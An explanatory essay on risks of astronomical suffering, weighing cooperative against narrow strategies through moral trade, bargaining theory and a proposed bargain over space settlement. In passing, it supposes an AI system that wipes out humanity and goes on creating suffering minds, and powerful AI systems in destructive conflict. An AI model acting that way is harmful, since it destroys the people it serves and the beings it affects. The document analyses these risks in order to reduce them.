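# Cooperative versus narrow approaches to reducing risks of astronomical suffering

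## Astronomical suffering and two ways to work against it

Risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are risks that the long-term future will contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. People who want to reduce them are a small minority even among those who try to influence the distant future, most of whom want above all for humanity to survive and do well. This minority must therefore choose between looking for reforms that people with other aims would also welcome, or at least not mind much, and looking only for whatever prevents the most suffering.

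Fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, according to *‘S-risks’*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Much of the groundwork comes from Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft software engineer who has published more than 100 essays on ethics, animal welfare and the far future. In 2013 he helped to start the Center on Long-Term Risk, which has been an independent British charity since the end of 2021, according to its *Transparency* page. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists conflict between powerful AI systems as its main research concern. Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies the ethics of suffering and ways to avert the worst futures. Its *Team* page still lists both of them, with Tomasik as an adviser. Most of the writing on s-risks comes from people connected with these two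 organisations, and many of them hold the moral views they defend, so agreement among their essays is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected writers would be.

### What counts as an s-risk

The usual definition comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), in which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they mean significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, excluding any that our actions cannot affect. The more such suffering one expects, the larger an event must be to count as an s-risk.

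Althaus and Gloor wanted to distinguish s-risks from existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 to include both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. In their example, some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion is unhappy, but the unhappy beings outnumber today's human population by a factor of about a million billion. The event is an s-risk, and it is an existential risk only in the weak sense that the future would have been better still if those beings had been happy too. Two people who agreed on every fact about this future could still disagree about whether it was a great success overall or the largest moral disaster ever.

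Other writers define s-risks differently. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than all current suffering. 80,000 Hours notes that people often use the term for outcomes worse than human extinction, and guesses that these are much less likely than extinction. That guess does not apply to the future with 10³⁵ happy beings, which few people would consider worse than extinction. An estimate of the probability of s-risks is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

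Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. Incidental s-risks are side effects. For example, an advanced AI system might run enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict what other agents will do, and those minds might be able to suffer, though philosophers dispute whether digital minds can. Agential s-risks involve intentional harm, as when one side in an escalating war threatens to bring about the worst outcome it can to make the other side yield. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. For example, wild animal suffering might be common on many planets. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would call the resulting suffering incidental, because humans would have caused it. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

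How the suffering arises affects the choice of strategy. Those who cause it incidentally are either indifferent to it or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the necessary sacrifice, so they might accept a substitute that requires giving up little. There is much less room to bargain with a sadist, who wants the suffering itself.

All these scenarios are speculative. Baumann calls them informed guesses and allows that together they might make up only a small fraction of the real risk. The nearest precedent is factory farming. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, cites figures showing that the meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards and about 70 billion a year by 2020. The animals' misery is a by-product of producing meat as cheaply as possible, not something farmers seek. But Baumann points out that factory farming is too small to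 be an s-risk, so people can learn about astronomical suffering from it only by analogy. Evidence from wars, elections or laboratory games is also indirect, because nobody has observed suffering on an astronomical scale.

### How much happiness can make up for suffering

How far these risks should dominate a person's plans depends partly on their value system, meaning the ultimate aims by which a person or group judges outcomes. In an introduction to the subject, Knutsson and Vinding define suffering-focused views as those that give "a foremost priority" to reducing suffering, and usually to reducing severe suffering. These views vary in strength. Strong negative utilitarianism, at the extreme, holds that only minimising suffering or ill-being matters. Other suffering-focused views also give some weight to happiness, though less than to suffering, or combine a duty to reduce suffering with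 rights that protect life and autonomy. Because such rights can forbid killing or destruction outright, a person can hold a suffering-focused view without wanting humanity to end.

A thought experiment in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) illustrates the appeal of prioritizing suffering. You can fly to one of two planets. On an inhabited planet, you could rescue 1,000 miserable beings and enable them to live happily. On an empty one, you could bring 1,000,000 happy beings into existence. Many people would go to the miserable beings. If misery and happiness are equally intense, someone who simply adds them up would make this choice only if they gave a unit of suffering about a thousand times the weight of a unit of happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally in existing beings could also make it, if they see little value in creating new ones. Both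 beliefs tend to put suffering first when the question is how many beings the future should contain, and the choice alone doesn't show which one a person holds.

Knutsson and Vinding discuss a well-known objection to the strictest version by the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Suppose we could create either a world of billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, or nothing at all. Strong negative utilitarianism implies that we should create nothing, which Hurka finds absurd. The objection is much weaker against a view that gives suffering a large but finite weight, or one that counts torture but not toothache. According to *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics*, most suffering-focused views include values other than reducing suffering, so the objection is a problem for only some of the people who would prioritise s-risks.

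Althaus and Gloor use the phrase "normative exchange rate" for the amount of happiness that, by a person's values, makes up for a given amount of suffering. Someone with a rate of one treats the two symmetrically. Someone who believes that nothing can make up for torture has, in effect, an infinite rate. On upside-focused views, securing a large and flourishing future matters most. People who hold these views usually have a low exchange rate, but their expectations about the future also matter. Even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally won't favor securing a large future if they expect it to be mostly miserable.

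### More tickets or better tickets

Althaus and Gloor compare preventing human extinction to buying lottery tickets, each of which is a chance at some long future. A few tickets lead to what nearly everyone would call a utopia, others to vast happiness mixed with serious suffering, and the worst to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Reducing s-risks improves the tickets humanity already holds rather than adding more.

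Simple arithmetic shows where the two camps disagree. Let H be the happiness and S the suffering expected if humanity survives, let N be one's exchange rate, and assume for simplicity that extinction leaves neither happiness nor suffering. Survival is then worth H − N × S, which is positive only if the ratio of H to S is greater than N. Some prominent effective altruists (members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good) told Althaus and Gloor privately that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. For a person with an exchange rate of 1,000, that ratio makes survival well worth having. If the same person comes to expect only a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, survival is worse than extinction.

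The disagreement is partly about forecasts. Althaus and Gloor consider a ratio of a million to one much too high, because it leaves almost no room for error or unforeseen dangers. They accept that the future will probably contain more happiness than suffering, perhaps much more, if one gives equal weight to the extremes of each. These ratios are judgements rather than data, since nobody can measure either quantity.

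The less contentious approach is to reduce future suffering without changing future happiness or the odds of survival. A safeguard that does this is an improvement for anyone who gives suffering any weight. Someone focused on the future's upside may think it a poor use of money but has no reason to oppose it. Making survival less likely or keeping the future small can also reduce expected suffering, but that person would then lose most of what they hoped for.

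Few interventions affect only the odds of survival or only the quality of the future. Greater global stability plausibly improves both. Disaster shelters might make survival more likely but the future worse, if the survivors rebuilt with worse values and fiercer arms races. Suffering could also continue after human extinction, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, an AI system that wiped out humanity might keep developing technology that causes animals or digital minds to suffer. In that case, preventing extinction would also prevent some of the suffering, and the two camps would want the same thing.

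### Cooperative and narrow, targeted and broad

A cooperative strategy means choosing and designing reforms so that people with different value systems gain from them, or lose little. A narrow strategy, also called a single-value strategy, means choosing and designing reforms only by how much suffering they prevent. A person who cares only about suffering may still cooperate, because having allies rather than enemies makes it easier to reduce suffering. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with differing values can each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight.

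Althaus and Gloor favor the cooperative approach and urge those who work on s-risks to complement efforts to prevent extinction instead of fighting them. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, adds the condition that people should generally limit themselves to measures against extinction that also reduce, or at least do not raise, the risk of large-scale severe suffering. Someone who values survival for its own sake might find this condition hard to accept, since many ways of helping humanity survive also keep the worst futures possible.

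It is easy to confuse this distinction with the one between targeted and broad interventions. A targeted intervention blocks a specific path to harm, and a broad one improves general conditions. DiGiovanni treats the two as ends of a spectrum. (80,000 Hours says "narrow" where DiGiovanni says "targeted", which adds to the confusion.) The two distinctions cut across each other, and DiGiovanni's guide mentions work that fits each combination:

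| | Targeted | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Research to prevent conflict between AI systems | Stable political institutions |
| **Narrow** | Lobbying against space settlement | Promoting suffering-focused ethics |

Research on conflict between AI systems deals with one path to disaster. Two powerful systems with different goals might fail to reach a deal that would have left both better off, and do terrible damage as a tactic. Researchers look, for example, for bargaining methods that still work when the two sides disagree about what is fair. Hardly anyone, whatever their values, gains from such a conflict, so the work is cooperative even though it targets one specific risk. Stable political institutions help prevent many kinds of disaster, including unforeseen ones. They make it harder for a cruel ruler to take power, and where politicians have to compromise, even a minority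 that cares about powerless beings can win some protection for them.

Lobbying against space settlement is as precise as research on AI conflict, since it tries to close off one route by which suffering could multiply. But it works against what many upside-focused people want most, and they can lobby back until both sides have spent their money for nothing. Promoting suffering-focused ethics is broad, because an s-risk can occur only if those who hold most of the power care too little to prevent it, but it is also narrow insofar as it tries to win people over to a single value system. DiGiovanni recommends a gentler form, which encourages moral reflection that open-minded people would endorse whatever they already believe about suffering. That change would move the activity some way up the table.

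### Three tests

Three things matter in comparing the strategies: tractability, robustness and moral cost.

Tractability is how much a given amount of effort is likely to change. Althaus and Gloor argue that steering away from whole classes of terrible outcomes may take less control than achieving a future full of happiness and free of suffering, which they compare to hitting a bull's-eye. DiGiovanni is more cautious, because the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which limits what anyone can gain by preventing them, and because present actions may have long-run effects that nobody can predict. One way to address this unpredictability is to focus on events that could lock the world into a particular state for a very long time. One then has to predict only whether an action makes that state more or less likely, though it may still be hard to tell which states are dangerous.

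An intervention is robust if it still helps when some of the assumptions behind it are wrong. Work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, might prevent an indifferent system from creating suffering minds as a by-product. But it might also give someone malevolent control of a very powerful technology. Partly for this reason, DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks.

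A strategy can wrong others along the way, whatever it achieves in the end. Knutsson considers it especially wrong to expose someone to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent for the sake of a benefit to someone else that doesn't relieve anything bad. People who support space settlement in exchange for safeguards against suffering may end up taking part in this. Trying to stop settlement altogether avoids that complicity, but it works against the hopes of people whose values, as Althaus and Gloor concede, are often legitimate.

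## How a compromise can give each side more than a contest

In the main example of Tomasik's essay on compromise, two movements race to build the first artificial general intelligence, a machine so capable that whoever controls it can impose their values on the whole future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the pain in them. Animal welfarists want to end most suffering in the wild, even if that means losing most wild habitats. Each side values total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

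Tomasik then suggests a deal. The welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, beginning with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They keep some members of every species and add robots and simulated wildlife that don't suffer when a predator eats them. The ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning. Each side then gets 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50. The numbers are only illustrative, but a group can do better in this way by giving up its chance of total victory.

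### Where the gain comes from

A graph can show the welfarists' value on one axis and the ecologists' value on the other. Every contest lies on the straight line between total victory for one side and total victory for the other. If the welfarists have a 30% chance of winning, they expect 30 out of 100 and the ecologists expect 70. The best possible deals form another line, the frontier, which shows the most that one side can get for each amount that the other side gets. If the frontier bulges outwards (economists call this shape concave), for any contest that either side might win, there is a deal that both would prefer.

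Tomasik expects such a bulge whenever two sets of values aren't complete opposites, because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first. Saving every species and all the large, majestic animals might give the ecologists most of what they want, and another billion termites would add little. The ecologists would therefore lose little by giving up those termites, which the welfarists may care about a great deal.

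Diminishing returns also make certainty valuable. Someone who gets most of what they want from the first half of the universe would rather have that half for sure than toss a coin for the whole, just as a homeowner would rather pay for insurance than risk losing the house. Tomasik's extreme case is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of themselves. A tiny share of the universe would satisfy this person almost completely, but their chance of winning the whole universe is close to zero.

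Even groups that don't mind risk can gain from a compromise if they need different things. Suppose one group wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another wants to simulate as many happy lives as possible. The first needs planets with iron and carbon, and the second needs stars for energy, so they can trade planets for stars.

### What a small minority can gain

People who put suffering first are unlikely to have an even chance in a contest over the future, so the uneven case matters more to them. As an illustration, suppose the frontier of possible deals is a quarter circle, u_A² + u_B² = 1, where u_A and u_B are the values that sides A and B get and 1 is total victory. If A has a 5% chance of winning, the expected value of a contest is 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. B loses nothing by accepting a deal worth 0.95 to it, and such a deal can give A up to √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31.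 The deals on the frontier that leave neither side worse off therefore give A between 0.05 and about 0.31, up to about six times what it could expect from a contest.

A can gain this much because the circle is almost flat near the point where B wins everything. Giving A 0.05 reduces B's payoff by only about 0.001, and giving A 0.20 reduces it by about 0.02.

The gains from compromise can be much smaller on a different curve. Tomasik illustrates the frontier between the ecologists' value E and the welfarists' value W with the formula E = 100 − W²/100. On that curve, welfarists with a 5% chance of winning could get as much as 22 from a compromise, but ecologists with the same chance could get less than 10. This is because the ecologists lose almost nothing by their first concessions, whereas the welfarists have to give up about half a point for every point the ecologists gain. Nobody has measured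 the frontier between people who want to prevent astronomical suffering and people who want a large future. The argument for compromise is strongest if some measures would prevent a lot of suffering and the majority would hardly notice them.

The frontier doesn't determine which deal the two sides will choose. A well-known solution by the mathematician John Nash picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Tomasik applies it to ecologists with an 80% chance of winning and welfarists with a 20% chance. The welfarists could get anything from 20 to about 45, and Nash's solution gives the ecologists 88 and the welfarists about 34. In the quarter-circle example, it gives the 5% minority about 0.20 and the majority about 0.98. Other solutions divide the gains differently, and real negotiators may follow none of them.

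### Why bargains follow power

No side has reason to accept less than it expects to get from fighting, so a side that is likely to win can demand more. Tomasik accepts that this amounts to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid it. Beings without power get only what others ask for on their behalf, even though a person may care equally about every sentient being.

The political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two people can divide $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise they can each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs of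 fighting. If neither side minds risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range moves with the odds of victory, so a side with a 10% chance of winning can't expect half the prize merely because half would be fair.

The gain in the ecologists' deal comes from the shape of the frontier, and it adds to the gains Fearon describes, which come from avoiding the losses of a fight. A race to build a dangerous technology also causes heavy losses, so groups may be able to make a deal even if their values leave them little else to trade.

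A side's bargaining power depends partly on guesses about its future. Tomasik thinks that the movement against wild animal suffering is small but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't settle early for minor concessions. The choice is like that of start-up founders deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. A movement that waits for a stronger position may likewise end up with a weaker one.

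A group can also gain leverage if it can help the other side. If a maker of paperclips is twice as powerful as a maker of staples, dividing all resources by power gives the staple maker a third. If the staple maker then finds a way to fit paperclips inside its staples, it can offer to do so in return for a larger share. Similarly, suffering reducers who found cheap ways to make AI systems both more useful and less likely to suffer would have something to offer besides their votes.

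### Trades between moral opponents

Bargains of this kind can also happen without an arms race. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines the term as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the purest cases, the exchange leaves each party better off by its own moral standards. Ord imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but doesn't think animals matter morally. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

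Even opponents on a single issue can trade if there is something else they both value. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a gun control charity. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. They needn't agree about how effective each campaign is. If each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective, each sees the two political donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. They should still make the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

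Few people make such deals. Before the American presidential election of 2012, a website called Repledge planned to pair donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord suspects that legal doubts stopped it, since the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the founder's request for advice. But *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a 2025 working paper by Pelc, reports that the commission eventually approved the plan and that the founder lacked the money to run it. Tomasik suggests broader reasons why opposed charities don't cancel out their spending. Each side may think its own campaign is more effective, and some donors may give mainly to show which side they're on.

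Pelc also puts the trade into a formula. Two partisans have $100 each, which they can give to their own party or to public parks. γ is how much a person values each dollar of advantage for their party, and α is how much they value each dollar for parks. If both give to their parties, the donations cancel and each person scores 0. If both give to parks, each scores 200α. But someone who breaks the deal while the other keeps it scores 100γ + 100α, which is more than 200α whenever γ is greater than α. In this formula, stronger partisanship (a higher γ) increases the temptation to cheat but doesn't change the value of a deal that both sides keep.

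Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans in 2024 to find out whether they would make such trades. In the first study, 86% said they would agree to redirect a party donation if an opponent did the same, and 73% said so about donations for or against abortion rights. A second study, in the last days of the presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, and 83% accepted. Strong partisans were less likely to agree (78%) than moderate ones (88%). When Pelc asked people in the first study for their main reservation, the most common specific answer was that the other person might not keep the deal.

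These results are encouraging, but nobody had to give up any money, and the other person was imaginary. They are also only proxy evidence about astronomical suffering. A willingness to send $100 to a children's hospital instead of a political party is weak evidence of whether a government or company would accept permanent limits on what it can do in space.

Ord distinguishes two things the parties have to trust each other about. Victoria must believe that Paul has really stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Receipts, inspections or a deposit that a cheat would forfeit can help with the first. The second is harder, because even Paul may not know what he would have done. People might also behave badly in order to be paid for stopping; someone who doesn't care about animals, for example, might take up eating meat. Ord doubts that such behavior would make moral trade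 harmful overall, because people who expected their offers to do more harm than good would stop making them.

### A bargain over space settlement

The most important trade for suffering reducers may be over space settlement. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) argues that settling space is more likely to increase total suffering than to decrease it. But many people care deeply about humanity spreading into space, so Tomasik recommends letting them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

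The quarter circle shows how a compromise could benefit both sides. Suppose that suffering reducers have a 5% chance of preventing settlement altogether, which would be worth 1 to them and 0 to the settlers, and that settlement without safeguards would be worth 0 to them and 1 to the settlers. A contest would then have an expected value of 0.05 for suffering reducers and 0.95 for settlers. If a set of safeguards would prevent a fifth of the expected suffering and reduce what the settlers hoped for by 2%, settlement with these safeguards would be worth 0.20 to suffering reducers and 0.98 to settlers, which is better for both than a contest. As before, the figures are illustrative, and real safeguards might prevent much less suffering or require the settlers to give up much more.

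One possible safeguard would restrict the software that settlers run. Tomasik imagines a future in which many groups want to use programs with "suffering subroutines", parts of a computation that can suffer, and compares these to pollution. Those who object could trade their claims to stars and planets for the others' agreement to use slightly less efficient programs that don't suffer. These claims are worth little to the objectors because, unlike most other groups, they aren't trying to fill the universe with anything.

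*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a simpler way to divide space. Most people would get the Milky Way and turn it into an ordinary kind of utopia. A minority of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, would get all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

Dividing up the galaxies wouldn't work for people who want to prevent suffering, because by their standards torture in somebody else's galaxy is as bad as torture in their own. They need rules that apply everywhere, which are harder to agree on than a border. Still, Forethought expects that if improving the lives of digital beings takes few resources, a minority who care about them could win large improvements by bargaining with a majority who mostly don't.

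Forethought is less hopeful about bargains between people who always consider twice the resources twice as good. Each has an ideal use for every star, and a mixture of the two uses is likely to be much worse by both standards. The exception is a "hybrid good", such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could satisfy two views with the same resources. Such people might lose very little from a ban on suffering if painless methods worked almost as well as painful ones. If painful methods were much more efficient, they would lose something on every star they settled.

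People with these aims may also become more common. Someone who is already enormously rich has met their easily satisfied desires, and Forethought points out that bargaining at that stage could give very different results from bargaining now. This is a reason for suffering reducers to seek a deal early, while settlers can still make concessions with little sacrifice. But Tomasik gives a reason to wait, which is that a growing movement can demand more later. Waiting seems riskier if the first settlers might leave before the movement has grown.

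### Who could sign it, and who could enforce it

At present, nobody could sign such a deal on behalf of either side. The few dozen people who work on s-risks can't commit everyone who puts suffering first, some of whom would refuse. Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars*, argues that nobody ought to start irreversible processes of space colonisation now. On the other side, the settlers would include rival governments and companies, as well as later generations who haven't agreed to anything. If one company accepted costly safeguards, another could go ahead without them.

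The suffering reducers also have little to offer. A promise to stop opposing settlement has value only if their opposition might succeed, and the illustration's 5% chance of success is surely far too high for a movement of this size. For now, the bargain mostly means showing restraint and hoping that others will reciprocate. A formal deal would probably need a larger coalition and a treaty or law to bind the settlers.

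Even if both sides were willing to sign, they would have to keep their parts of the bargain at different times. The settlers get what they want when the suffering reducers drop their opposition and the ships leave, but the suffering reducers benefit only if the settlers obey the rules for millions of years afterwards. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer the bargain to a fight but at least one would later have a reason to break it. Powell (2006) connects several such problems to large, rapid shifts in power. Space settlement could cause an extreme shift of this kind, because a group that controlled other star systems might have nothing to fear from those who stayed behind.

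Distance makes a compromise harder to enforce. Tomasik imagines a congress at the center of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Delegates sent from the edge as digital signals would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. A galaxy that broke the rules might destroy the inspectors. Within the Milky Way, a round trip would take about 100,000 years, which is far more manageable but still very slow for catching someone running a cruel simulation.

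Tomasik suggests agreeing on terms before the first probes leave, either by giving each faction its own region or by sending the same agreed mixture of values everywhere. Every region could also contain members of all the factions, to watch one another. The uniform mixture seems better for suffering reducers than separate regions, because it would put someone who objects to suffering wherever it might occur. But these arrangements would fail if the settlers' values changed over time or if one faction in a region wiped out the others.

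Forethought is more optimistic about enforcement and thinks superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. If so, the settlers could build the safeguards into their machines before departure, and the suffering reducers could inspect them while they still had some influence. But nobody has shown how to build a machine that keeps its goals for billions of years. A small group that gained control of a superintelligent AI might also refuse to bargain, since it could ignore everyone else. Or a group might undermine the bargain by threatening to cause suffering unless others made concessions.

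Suffering reducers can be untrustworthy partners. Ord observes that people who judge actions only by their consequences will often think it right to break a deal once the other side has done its part, if nobody can punish them or find out. A strong negative utilitarian who found a way to halt settlement after receiving the safeguards would be tempted to use it. Settlers who know this have reason to prefer partners who believe that breaking a promise is wrong in itself.

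### When there is no deal to find

Fearon's argument assumes that neither side likes gambling, that the two sides can divide what they're fighting over, and that there is a true probability of victory, which both can estimate. Each assumption can fail in practice.

Some values make a contest more attractive than a compromise. Tomasik imagines someone who wants to turn matter into a single happy brain and believes that the brain's value grows with the square of its size. All the available matter, M, would produce a brain worth M², but half of it would produce one worth only M²/4. An even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2 on average, so this person would rather gamble than accept half for certain. For such values, the frontier of possible compromises curves inwards. Tomasik thinks that such people are rare.

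The two sides could still avoid a fight by drawing lots for the whole prize, if they could trust the loser to accept the result. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts, according to Fearon. Ord recommends a coin toss to two people who could achieve more together but would each rather work alone than join the other's project. A lottery would appeal much less to suffering reducers in a dispute over space, since losing could mean that space is settled without any safeguards.

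Compromise offers the least when the two sides' values are directly opposed. If one side wants only paperclips and the other only staples, and no object can be both, then a guaranteed two-thirds of the universe is worth as much to the paperclip maker as a two-thirds chance of all of it. Tomasik acknowledges that such sides gain nothing from compromise unless they dislike risk or, as in Fearon's example, fighting uses up resources. Suffering reducers seldom face such direct opposition, because hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. But they would come close to it if they campaigned to stop space settlement altogether, since people who want to settle space would find it harder to give up half of the settlement than to give up a cruel way of running it.

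Political polarization can have a similar effect. Pelc points out that opponents on one issue can trade only if they find another issue on which they aren't opponents. As people's views on religion, science and the environment come to follow their party, such issues become harder to find. If support for space settlement became associated with one party and concern for digital minds with the other, a deal that is easy to imagine now could become very hard to make.

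Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for commitments that people refuse to put a price on. Tomasik cites evidence that offering money for them makes people less willing to compromise. In Pelc's first study, participants who read that members of Congress trade votes became less willing to trade, although Pelc had expected this information to make moral trade seem more normal. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions mainly by duties and absent among those who judge them mainly by consequences.

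Both sides in a bargain over space settlement may have sacred values. Someone who sees reaching the stars as humanity's purpose may be insulted by an offer of money to stay home, and someone who believes nothing can justify torture may refuse to discuss an acceptable amount of it. People are more willing to trade one sacred value for another, according to Tomasik, so it might help to offer settlers recognition that their goal is worthy if they accept the principle that no settlement may create beings in torment.

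Fearon doubts that many disputed issues are inherently indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, began with a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The candidates could in theory have taken turns, but an alternating monarchy would have broken too many conventions for anyone to propose it seriously. Powell likewise argues that there are bargains both sides would prefer to war even when they can't divide the issue itself. This is somewhat encouraging for suffering reducers, but such a bargain reduces suffering only if it is carried out.

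Finally, the sides may disagree about who would win. In Fearon's $100 example, if both people are certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. They could try to resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate their strength to get a better deal.

The same thing can happen on the quarter circle. Suppose the minority expects to grow and puts its chance of shaping the future at 20%, while the majority puts that chance at 1%. The majority then insists on at least 0.99, which leaves the minority with at most 0.14, but the minority won't accept less than 0.20. If the minority lowered its estimate to 10%, they could agree on any deal that gave it between 0.10 and 0.14. Movements tend to be hopeful about their own growth, and no election or war has yet tested how much influence suffering reducers would have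 over the settlement of space.

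## Reciprocity, reputation and correlated choices

Groups with different values can do each other favors and hope for favors in return, even when nobody can sign or enforce a deal. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik argues that doing this often benefits a group, even one that sees no value in what the other side wants.

### The Emacs and Vi game

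Tomasik imagines a university fair where two clubs promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. Each club thinks the other's editor does harm, so it counts every sign-up the rival gets as losing half a sign-up of its own. An hour spent on general organising, such as publicity and refreshments, brings 10 sign-ups to each club, which is worth 10 − ½ × 10 = 5 to the club that does the work. An hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 sign-ups and the rival none, which is worth 15.

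If each club has an hour to give, these are the results, with the Emacs club's score first:

| | Vi helps organise | Vi works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps organise** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its own booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

The Emacs club scores 10 more by working on its own booth, whatever the Vi club does. It gets 20 instead of 10 if the Vi club helps, and 7.5 instead of −2.5 if the Vi club doesn't. The same is true for the Vi club, so in a single round each club does best to defect, meaning to look after itself at the other's expense. But if both defect, they get 7.5 each, when they could have had 10 each by helping each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

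A club that helps loses 10, and the other club gains 12.5. The clubs would face the same kind of dilemma without hostility. If each counted only its own sign-ups, it would lose 5 by helping and gain 10 from the other's help. Hostility makes cooperation less rewarding relative to what each club gives up.

### How often groups must meet

If the fair takes place every year, a club that defects this year may lose the other's help next year. Suppose each club helps until the other fails to, and then never helps again. Let w be the weight a club gives to the next fair compared with this one, which combines the chance that there will be another fair with how much the club cares about it. A club that always helps gets 10 + 10w + 10w² + …, or 10/(1 − w). A club that defects gets 20 now and 7.5 at every later fair, or 20 + 7.5w/(1 − w). Helping is at least as good if

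w ≥ (20 − 10)/(20 − 7.5) = 0.8.

Without hostility, the threshold would be only 0.5. Tit for tat, the milder strategy of copying the other side's last move, needs the same weight of 0.8 in this game. But one forgiving move can end a feud under tit for tat, whereas a single misunderstanding ends cooperation for good under permanent retaliation.

If a club cares equally about every fair, a weight of 0.8 means an 80% chance after each fair that there will be another, or five fairs on average. Groups that meet rarely may fall below this weight. Suppose there is a 95% chance each year that both groups survive and stay in contact. With a fair every year, the weight is 0.95, which is more than enough. With a fair every five years, it falls to about 0.77, and cooperation breaks down. Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which fair will be the last. Neither has a reason to help at that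 fair, so neither has anything to lose by defecting at the one before.

This makes cooperation harder over events that happen only once, such as the launch of the first self-sustaining space settlement. Groups can improve their chances of cooperating by exchanging many small favors in the years beforehand instead of relying on a single large one.

### Reputation and cheap favors

The threshold of 0.8 applies when only the injured club retaliates. If other groups hear what happened, a defector may lose their help too, so a good reputation can be worth having even when two groups will never meet again. Tomasik adds that people often return favors out of gratitude, even when they have nothing further to gain. Norms can also spread. In the 1980s and 1990s, scores of states that had stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty joined it, partly because respectable countries were expected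 to. But inspections and political pressure also supported that norm, and suffering reducers have no equivalent.

A small movement may need a good reputation more than a large one. Vinding (2020) argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that people are less willing to join or help a movement that seems hostile. Most people would give at least weak support to preventing intense suffering if it required only a trivial sacrifice, and an unfriendly campaign could lose that support. Vinding also worries about revenge. If some of the worst s-risks come from conflict and hatred, people who antagonise others in the name of reducing suffering may give someone a motive to attack what they care about.

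Under Tomasik's proposed rule, you help other value systems when you can do them a lot of good with little sacrifice, and you give up small gains that would do them a lot of harm. The more powerful the other value system, the stronger the reason to do this. If its supporters defect, you stop helping until they cooperate again.

Cooperation in this game is much easier to sustain when helping requires little sacrifice. If each club could give up 1 to do the other a favor worth 12.5, each would need to give the next fair a weight of only 0.08. If everyone kept their promises, any favor worth more to the recipient than the helper gave up would be worth doing, because the recipient could make up the helper's loss and share what was left. In practice, some favors go unnoticed or unreturned. Tomasik also points out that recipients may think the helper shares their aims, and so feel they owe nothing.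 A suffering reducer who works to prevent human extinction could easily have this problem.

Although much of this depends on being seen, Tomasik advises against helping rivals in public while undermining them in secret, because one slip could ruin a group's reputation and people may give themselves away without noticing. Tomasik argues that it is safer to become someone who really wants to help, and that a group that chooses not to cooperate shouldn't hide it. Tomasik notes in support that almost every culture has some version of the Golden Rule, which would be odd if secret cheating usually benefited the cheater. But that evidence comes from everyday life, where people meet often and gossip, so it is weaker for a single hidden decision with enormous stakes. Tomasik admits that the advice involves a little faith.

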